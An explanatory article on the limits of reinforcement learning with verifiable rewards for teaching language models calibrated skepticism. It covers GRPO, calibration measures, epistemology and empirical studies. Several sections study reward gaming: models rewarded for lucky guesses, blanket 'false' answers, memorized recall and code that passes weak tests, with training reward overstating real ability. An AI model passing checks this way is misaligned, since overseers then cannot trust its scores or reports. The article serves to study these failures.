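# Limits of verifiable rewards for teaching language models calibrated skepticism

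## What verifiable rewards are and what calibrated skepticism means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a question, a second program checks the answer against a known one, and the training procedure changes the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Calibrated skepticism means trusting each piece of evidence as far as its reliability warrants, with confidence that matches how often one is right. For example, it involves believing a careful newspaper more readily than a rumor, but neither completely.

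People now ask language models to check claims, sort through conflicting studies and estimate whether some event will happen, so a cheap way to train calibrated skepticism would be very useful. It is much less clear whether RLVR can teach it, because the checker scores the answer and not how the model reached it. A model can answer correctly by weighing the evidence, recalling a memorized answer, guessing, or labeling every claim false on a test where most claims are false.

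### From question to update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report for a family of openly released models. The established method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to get high scores from the reward model. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *CurES* (2025) writes out the simplest version, the correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

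Training runs in a loop. The trainer picks a question with a known answer, and the model attempts it several times. Each attempt, or rollout, contains reasoning and a final answer, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The checker extracts each final answer and scores it. An update then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

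The Tulu team ran this loop on about 30,000 prompts: school mathematics problems, harder competition problems, and instructions with a constraint that a program can check. For the school problems, the checker compared the last number in the response with the answer key. The smaller of two models improved its accuracy on the matching test from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, fell from 56.1 to 55.0. That drop is too small to mean much, but it provides no evidence that training on checkable problems improves truthfulness.

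Mathematics is one of several areas where a checker is available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic, database lookups for factual questions, and the final result of a game.

The best-known demonstration of the method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The researchers gave equal weight to correct answers and to a fixed layout that separated the reasoning from the answer, and put no constraint on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative solutions. Nobody had rewarded the checking directly. This is probably the strongest reason for optimism about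 teaching good judgment through RLVR, since a reward on the final answer can evidently produce a useful habit when the habit helps the model get answers right. Double-checking nearly always helps in mathematics, but weighing evidence helps only if the training questions are ones the model answers worse without it.

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, and it is only as reliable as the program and its answer key. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, RLVR removes the errors of a learned reward model and can fail in only one way, when solutions pass the check without being correct. That failure can be serious, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. The paper also shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers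 that a checker accepts, and its proposed remedy needs extra feedback from audits.

### One group of eight rollouts

To see what an update pays for, it helps to work through one. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of this kind of training. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same question:

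advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts and three are correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375. The population standard deviation, which is the version *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies, is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. The update makes the text of the correct rollouts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

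The calculation does not take the reasoning into account. In outcome-only GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If one correct rollout compared two sources carefully, another contained an answer memorized from earlier training, and the third was a guess, all three get +1.29. A wrong rollout that weighed the evidence well but relied on a good source that made a rare mistake gets −0.77, the same as the careless wrong ones. GRPO also limits how far one update can push a token's probability and can include a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but neither depends on the quality of the reasoning. Process supervision is meant to address this by giving feedback on individual steps.

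Giving wrong answers a negative reward, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, adds no deterrent to guessing when there are only two possible rewards. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so +1 and −1 yield exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. Correct answers get larger advantages when they are rarer. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, whether it succeeded through skill or luck. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) notes for questions that are too easy or too hard.

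### Evidence and its reliability

Calibrated skepticism can be split into three testable requirements. A model should weigh evidence by its reliability, and its confidence should match its accuracy. Its answer should also depend on the evidence, so that different evidence would have led to a different answer.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the first requirement exact. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 30%, the chance a reasonable person would give it before hearing from anyone, and a source that is right 80% of the time supports it. The source supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability that the claim is true and the source supports it is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it is false and the source supports it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Given the source's support,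 the claim's probability should rise by 33 percentage points, to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. If the source is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.165 ÷ 0.480, or 34%, a rise of only 4 points.

Blanket distrust, the habit of discounting evidence whether or not it is reliable, leaves the estimate at 30% for both the weak and the strong source. This is nearly right for the weak source, so distrust can look like good judgment on a test full of weak sources. But it ignores most of the information the strong source provides. Blanket trust makes the opposite mistake and raises the estimate to 63% for both sources.

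Even a bad source can be informative. If a source is wrong 80% of the time, its support should lower the claim from 30% to about 10%, exactly as a denial from the good source would. Only a source that is right half the time deserves no weight at all. (These figures assume that a source errs equally often on true and false claims, which real sources often don't.)

The requirement that the answer depend on the evidence is meant to rule out parametric recall, which is answering from what the model memorized in training. A model that had memorized whether the claim is true could ignore both sources and still score better than one that answers 63%, and a correctness reward would reinforce this. An experimenter can detect the problem by reversing the evidence. When the good source switches from supporting the claim to denying it, the probability should fall from 63% to about 10%. If the probability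 doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on that source.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, the gap in that bin is 15 points. If it gives another 40 at 60% and gets 24 right, the gap is zero. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

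Someone can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in picking out wrong answers, for example by always saying 60% and being right 60% of the time. Picking them out requires discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 30%. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

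The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Saying 80% and being right costs 0.04; saying 80% and being wrong costs 0.64. Four imaginary forecasters, each of whom answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, show how the measures come apart:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Average Brier score |
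|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on 50 answers (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Always 95% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The forecaster that gives 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones separates the two perfectly, but it still has the worst Brier score because it gave 98% confidence to 40 wrong answers.

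The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, which rewards exaggeration. RLCR, a reward that subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, relies on properness to keep a model's stated confidence honest.

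These measures all apply to numbers, which a reader may never see. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every answer as a flat assertion. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its wording misleads the reader about the 15 wrong answers. The example shows that a model has to convey its confidence to the reader. DeVilling's conclusion that calibration measures the wrong thing for honest communication seems too strong, though, since a model needs accurate confidence before it can express it.

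### Skill at spotting falsehoods, and a lean toward "false"

A model sorting true claims from false ones can appear more skeptical either because it has become better at telling them apart or because it just answers "false" more often. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century to study radar and perception, separates these two effects.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 false claims and 100 true ones. Before training, it flags 60 of the false claims and 20 of the true ones as false. After training, it flags 85 of the false claims and 48 of the true ones. A test made only of false claims would show a large improvement, but overall accuracy falls from 70% to 68.5%. Signal detection theory measures skill by converting each rate into a position on the normal (bell) curve and taking the difference, called d′ ("d-prime"). Here d′ is 0.25 −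 (−0.84), about 1.1, before training and 1.04 − (−0.05), again about 1.1, afterwards, so the model's skill has not changed. Training has only lowered its criterion, the amount of suspicion it takes to trigger the answer "false". If the model had still flagged only 20 true claims, d′ would have risen to about 1.9, showing that it had become better at telling true claims from false ones. Tests and training sets for skepticism therefore need both true and false claims.

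### Epistemic virtue and epistemic luck

Philosophers have debated for decades how much a right answer is worth when someone reaches it by a poor method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes an epistemic (or intellectual) virtue as a cognitive excellence, innate or acquired, that reliably leads its owner to the truth. A belief is true by epistemic luck when it turns out true for some reason other than such a virtue.

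*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives the classic examples of true beliefs that are held for good reasons but are not knowledge. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and his belief is true only because he also has ten coins in his pocket, which he did not know.

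Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, argues that to say someone knows something is to credit them with getting it right. They earn that credit only if their own reliable abilities are an important part of why they got it right. He compares two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In one, Griffey leaps and takes the ball in his outstretched glove. In the other, he trips, and the ball bounces off his head and drops into the glove. Both count as catches, but only the first is to his credit. Similarly, a person who reads the time from a stopped watch at the one moment it happens to be correct earns no credit for being right, and so doesn't know the time.

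In an interview with Marshall (2016) in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Ernest Sosa calls a success "apt" when it comes from competence, and contrasts it with a quiz-show contestant's guess at the truth. He says an archer should shoot when the shot would be apt and otherwise refrain. The archer can err either by shooting when success is too unlikely or by refraining when a shot would have been reliable enough. An archer who shoots only at targets a foot away would hardly ever miss, but Sosa finds that competence unimpressive. Blanket distrust likewise avoids accepting falsehoods but shows little competence.

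Jennifer Lackey's *Knowledge and credit* (2009) defends her earlier argument that the credit view of knowledge is false. In her best-known case, a newcomer to a city gets correct directions from the first passer-by. The newcomer surely knows the way now, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Greco's example of a person who learns a lottery result from a newspaper suggests a partial reply, since he credits the reader with the good sense to believe a reliable source. That good sense is what calibrated skepticism requires, whether or not knowledge requires credit.

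A harder disagreement is over whether reliability is enough. Zagzebski (2000), in *Responses*, holds that knowledge also requires the right motives, such as a desire for truth and fairness to the evidence, and that "mere machine-like reliability" does not suffice. By her standard, it is doubtful that any reward could produce the virtue. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take the functional view that an AI system serves the same function as a virtuous thinker if it reliably behaves truthfully, acknowledges its limits and revises its conclusions, whatever its internal states. They want developers to reward models for describing their own uncertainty accurately as well as for being right. A trainer can work only with the functional version, because a checker cannot score motives. But even that version requires a reliable disposition,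 and the correctness reward in the group of eight gave the lucky guess and the careful comparison the same +1.29.

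## Working out which habits a correctness reward pays for

Over thousands of updates, training reinforces careful comparison of sources more than guessing, because guesses are wrong more often. One can predict what training will reinforce by listing the habits a model could use on the training questions and estimating how often each one gives the right answer. The list might include weighing the evidence, recalling a memorized answer, trusting whichever source has a reputable label, and answering "false" to everything. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a habit becomes more common if it is right more often than the model's average and less common if it is right less often, regardless of how sound the habit is otherwise.

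### Two worked examples

Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time. The other 80% contain flawed reasoning, which leads to the right answer 30% of the time. Out of 100 rollouts, 18 reach the right answer through sound reasoning and 24 through flawed reasoning. So 24 of the 42 rewarded rollouts, or 57%, contain flawed reasoning. Someone who read only the rewarded rollouts might conclude that training was teaching the model to reason badly.

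That conclusion would be wrong because it ignores the penalties for wrong answers. With an average reward of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.494, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.18 and each wrong one gets −0.85. Sound rollouts therefore average +0.97 and flawed ones average −0.24, so training shifts the model toward sound reasoning. If the share of sound rollouts rises to half and the success rates stay the same, only 25% of the rewarded rollouts are flawed.

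Now suppose the task is to judge whether documents are true, and 80 of the 100 training documents are false. Answering "false" every time scores 80. A careful reader who is right 78% of the time, on true and false documents alike, scores 78 and loses. If half the documents are false, answering "false" every time scores only 50 and the careful reader wins easily. The same reward can therefore teach blanket distrust or careful reading, depending on the mix of documents. (With 80 true documents, it would teach blanket trust.)

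Under GRPO, the break-even share of false documents can be lower than the 78% one would expect. If half the rollouts use each habit, answering "false" has an average advantage of +0.35 on a false document and −0.80 on a true one, so training reinforces it once more than about 70% of the documents are false. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly every rollout gets right.

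Answering "false" every time maximizes the expected reward, because even a document the careful reader judges true is more likely to be false. True documents are so rare that one judged true has only a 47% chance of being true (0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156 for true documents judged true, against 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.176 for false ones judged true). A document judged false has less than a 7% chance of being true. That difference would be very useful to someone deciding which documents to investigate further, but a reward for the final verdict gives no credit for it.

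### The case for correctness rewards

The most developed argument that correctness rewards teach good reasoning comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their theorem is the general form of the first worked example. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, meaning reasoning that is logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages are:

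correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these give the +0.97 and −0.24 above. The theorem's main assumption, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, is that α is greater than β. If it holds, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one, and the share of correct reasoning should rise throughout training.

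This result depends on α being greater than β. In the example with 80 false documents, α is 78% and β is 80%, so the same formulas predict that training will favor the flawed habit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. A model may have picked up biases in its earlier training that happen to give right answers, and RLVR could reinforce them. They suggest two possible remedies, human feedback and learning from solutions that the model didn't write.

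It is also safer to compare habits one at a time, because the average β for all flawed reasoning can hide a shortcut that works. Suppose 20% of rollouts are sound, as before, another 10% recall a memorized answer that is always right, and the remaining 70% are guesses that are right 20% of the time. Flawed reasoning still succeeds 30% of the time overall, so the theorem applies. But recall has an average advantage of +1.18, compared with +0.97 for sound reasoning. As guessing becomes rarer, recall makes up a growing share of the flawed rollouts and β rises toward 100%. Eventually β passes α, and the share of sound reasoning starts to fall.

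### Does the reasoning improve?

The usual measure in this debate is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. When K is large, a base model (the model before RLVR) often catches up with the trained one. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that RLVR only makes a model's existing solutions more likely. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's successes are lucky, and proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a second model also approves the written chain of thought (CoT).

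On two years of a high-school mathematics competition, their trained model stayed ahead of its base model by this measure at every K up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on one that contains many physics problems. In a separate training run, the share of right answers with approved reasoning rose from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can correct little at that point, because a group in which every answer is right gives no training signal.

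All of this relies on the judge noticing bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. They used three judges, including the one from the original study, and measured how often each approved the solution:

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
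| One number in the middle changed, final answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to the wrong number in the middle of a solution. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and the original judge approved most solutions whatever was wrong with them. Some of the changed numbers may have been harmless slips, but that can't explain why two judges were more lenient when the wrong answer appeared in more places.

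Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and only 4.1 for a newer one. Newer models may reason better, or their write-ups may just be more consistent, and these judges can't distinguish between the two explanations. This criticism doesn't affect the theorem, but it greatly weakens the main evidence that real training follows it.

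In a small study, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR made the individual steps in a 0.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers more coherent. This doesn't settle the question either, because their grading model was only 57.8% accurate against human labels, and steps that look fine individually may not add up to a valid solution.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training, as its first-try accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted arithmetic errors in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend. This null result comes from one small model with a small gain in accuracy. It is also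 compatible with the theorem, since a model could use sound reasoning more often without getting better at representing mistakes.

### How common are lucky answers?

Small models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 100 problems that several 1.5-billion-parameter models had all answered correctly. The model trained with ordinary GRPO used spurious reasoning in 32% of its solutions, compared with 18% for the model trained with a variant that also rewards agreement between rollouts.

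Penalizing good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may be a bigger problem than rewarding bad reasoning that leads to a right one. *EP-GRPO* (2026) used a language model to grade individual solution steps on 500 mathematics problems without showing it whether the final answer was right. In correct solutions, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but got a positive advantage, while in incorrect solutions, 51.5% of the steps were right but got a negative one.

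Results look somewhat better for stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error, counting any false step, whether or not the answer depended on it. However, the researchers deliberately chose questions whose answers are hard to guess, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with a true-or-false verdict.

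In the most striking lucky answers, the correct result appears with no valid derivation. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a miracle step in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs, which both failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explaining where it came from. It checked a single case and declared the problem solved.

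The researchers had trained this 4-billion-parameter model with a plain correctness reward. Among its right answers, annotators counted 131 flaws of six kinds:

- transformations whose preconditions the model hadn't checked (34)
- numerical coincidences (22)
- general rules inferred from a few cases (21)
- miracle steps (21)
- unproven assumptions that happened to hold (18)
- errors that didn't affect the answer (15)

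To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This is consistent with the model having memorized the answers, but it is only a correlation, and the rate was high even for solutions with other flaws.

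The researchers also gave stronger models 32 problems on which the small model's right answers had all relied on flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates would be lower on ordinary problems, since the researchers picked these for being prone to lucky answers. When they replaced the correctness reward with one that graded the reasoning, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, although Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the grading criteria and judged the results.

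A better answer-checking program wouldn't solve this. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *ContextRL* that even an ideal checker needs more information than the final answer, such as a full reference solution.

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A true-or-false verdict is a multiple-choice question with two options, so experiments on multiple choice are directly relevant to training skepticism. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the probability of a reward into a part from sound reasoning and a part from flawed reasoning. They model the chance that flawed reasoning ends at the right option as:

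(1 − λ)s + λ/n

The number of options is n, and λ is the weight of random guessing. The term s is the chance of favoring the right option for some other bad reason, for example because the wrong options (the distractors) are obviously wrong. Adding options reduces λ/n, and making the distractors more tempting reduces s.

Adding answer options and improving the distractors both made the reward more accurate. Going from 2 options to 10 cut the rate of right answers with flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%, and better distractors cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. A language model judged whether the reasoning was flawed, and people then verified its judgments.

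The effects on learning were less even. Guo and colleagues trained two models on two-option questions and tested them on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 46.7% after training with a randomly chosen distractor, 47.0% with the distractor that had fooled it most often, and 39.9% with the one that had fooled it least. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 52.4%, 53.2% and 49.4%. The weakest distractors clearly lowered scores, but the strongest were barely better than random ones. Models also tended to do best when the training questions had as many options as the test questions, which suggests part of what they learned was specific to the format.

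*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO pushes models toward guessing because it gives large advantages to rare right answers. If 16 rollouts answer a question with 4 options, random guessing should produce about 4 right answers, yet a single right answer among the 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 even if it was a guess.

I think this is only partly right. If the model guesses at random in every rollout, the one large reward and the 15 small penalties cancel out, so the habit of guessing isn't reinforced. The update adds noise and may teach the model the answer to that one question. Always answering "false" is a more serious problem because it succeeds on the same kind of question every time.

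Wang and colleagues also found that 55.95% of the problems in a supposedly open-ended mathematics set have short answers from a limited range, but their estimates imply that a random guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time across the whole set. Their remedy gives right answers the same advantage however rare they are. It raised a small model's average over eight tests from 34.2% to 36.6%, though an existing variant of GRPO reached 36.3%. The remedy doesn't distinguish guessing from reasoning either.

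### Checkers that pass wrong answers

A faulty checker can also reward a bad habit. Random errors do less harm than systematic ones because they don't favor any particular wrong answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors in up to 15% of the checks did little harm to RLVR. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic acceptance of wrong answers sometimes made training collapse. An answer key that marks every unproven claim as false would contain this kind of systematic error.

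Zhang measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with five repetitions. The two conditions differed only in the tests a program had to pass to earn the reward. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task.

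The original tests rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the larger set, and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the larger set, such as invalid inputs. Even so, the models trained on the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, so anyone judging the model by that reward would have overestimated it.

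The likely explanation is that the model never learned to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong hardly changed during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. When a wrong program and a right one both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. This is reassuring about short runs with small models, but a larger model or a longer run might learn to exploit the tests.

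Zhang's method for finding weak tests in advance needs little enough compute to use routinely. It samples 16 attempts per task from the untrained model, keeps those that pass the original tests, and counts how many of them fail stricter ones. Tasks with a high failure rate were usually the ones where false passes later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80).

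## Keeping the model from answering from memory

A model with a search tool can get a factual question right in at least three ways. It can search and take the answer from the documents it finds, answer from memory without searching, or search, ignore the documents and answer from memory anyway. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correctness reward gives all three the same credit.

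Keeping the model from answering from memory matters for training calibrated skepticism because a model that remembers the answer gains nothing by reading the documents. It may even lose the reward if one of them misleads it.

### When recall is the right choice

Answering from memory is often better than looking something up. Looking up the capital of France wastes time, and a model shouldn't abandon a fact it knows well because one web page contradicts it. A model can use Bayes' theorem to weigh memory as one more source. Suppose its memory is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions of some kind, and a document that is right 80% of the time contradicts it. The odds in favor of memory are 0.95 × 0.2 to 0.05 × 0.8, so memory has an 83% chance of being right. If memory is right only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 27% and the model should accept the document's answer.

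Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how five models respond when a prompt contradicts what they remember, by pairing 450 factual questions with a sentence that gave a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time when the sentence came with the question, and 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer. In the second setup, all five models resisted the false answer more often on popular subjects, which makes sense if they remember popular facts more reliably.

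The instructions mattered even more. Models told to rely on the document followed it nearly every time, while models told to use their own knowledge still followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time. A training question should therefore make clear whether the model may answer from memory, because otherwise the answer key may penalize a reasonable choice.

### Correctness rewards can strengthen recall

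In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families to answer factual questions closed-book (without documents), rewarding correct answers. The models wrote no reasoning. The researchers removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training, so the models couldn't improve by learning the test answers. Accuracy still rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%.

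Most of this improvement came from facts the models already had. The untrained models could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts, and training made them more likely to do so on the first attempt. For about 18% of the training questions, the right answer never appeared in 128 attempts before training, yet training on these questions alone produced about 83% of the full gain. During training, a right answer occasionally appeared, and GRPO reinforced it. The method failed on SimpleQA, a very hard question set on which the models' accuracy stayed at about 4% to 5%.

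The experiment shows that training may enable a model to answer questions from memory that it couldn't answer that way before. But these models had no documents to read, so the experiment can't show that a model with documents would learn to ignore them.

### Gains from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding right answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a competition held in 2025, after the model's release.

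Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards merely bring out answers the model had memorized, because the test problems were in its original training data (contamination). *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen, when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues also found that only accurate rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

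Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the model. As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, it assigned increasingly high probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers copied internal activity from a trained Qwen into the original, layer by layer, and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could also raise or lower accuracy on contaminated tests by adjusting particular neurons.

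The neuron adjustments are good evidence that a memorization shortcut exists, but weaker evidence of how much of the gain it explains, because the researchers treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. On a test without leaks, they found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute that gain to abilities the model already had and to better formatting.

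Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, deny that contamination is the cause. They found that random rewards also helped a stronger Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, while a small Qwen model with probable contamination didn't make similar gains. So contamination isn't enough to produce the effect. It might still be necessary, since they say that the stronger Llama's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

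They also reject the explanation from Rulin Shao's team that GRPO's limit on the size of updates favors answers the model already finds likely. They estimate that the limit contributes at most about one-seventeenth as much to the update as the rewards do. They propose instead that strong models make fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. This can explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve, because under random rewards the expected advantage of a right answer is zero.

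The most recent evidence suggests that memorized answers can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training. They trained each version 16 times on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier version, that version started at 2.5% and gained 0.6 points on average, while the later version started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, with its best run reaching 80.0%.

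In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates sometimes push a model into using an ability it already has. The gap between the average and best runs suggests that this depends heavily on luck.

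Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on old tests, and ability the model already had but wasn't using explains gains on new problems. In both cases the score rises even though the reward taught the model nothing about which answers are right. Before attributing a gain to the reward, a trainer should compare several runs that use it with several that use random rewards, on questions written after the model's original training.

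### Three procedures for catching recall

The simplest remedy is to train only on questions the model can't answer closed-book. The trainer hides the documents, lets the model attempt each question several times, and discards any it gets right. This removes few questions when the model is small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, answered 14% of Natural Questions closed-book and 3% of MuSiQue, a set whose questions require two to four steps.

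True-or-false questions need a more careful filter. A model that guesses at random gets at least one of three attempts right 87.5% of the time, so discarding every question the model ever answers correctly would remove most of them even if it knew none of the answers. It is better to make more attempts at each question and discard those on which the model clearly beats chance. The trainer should also repeat the filter during training, since Yang and colleagues found that recall improves as training proceeds.

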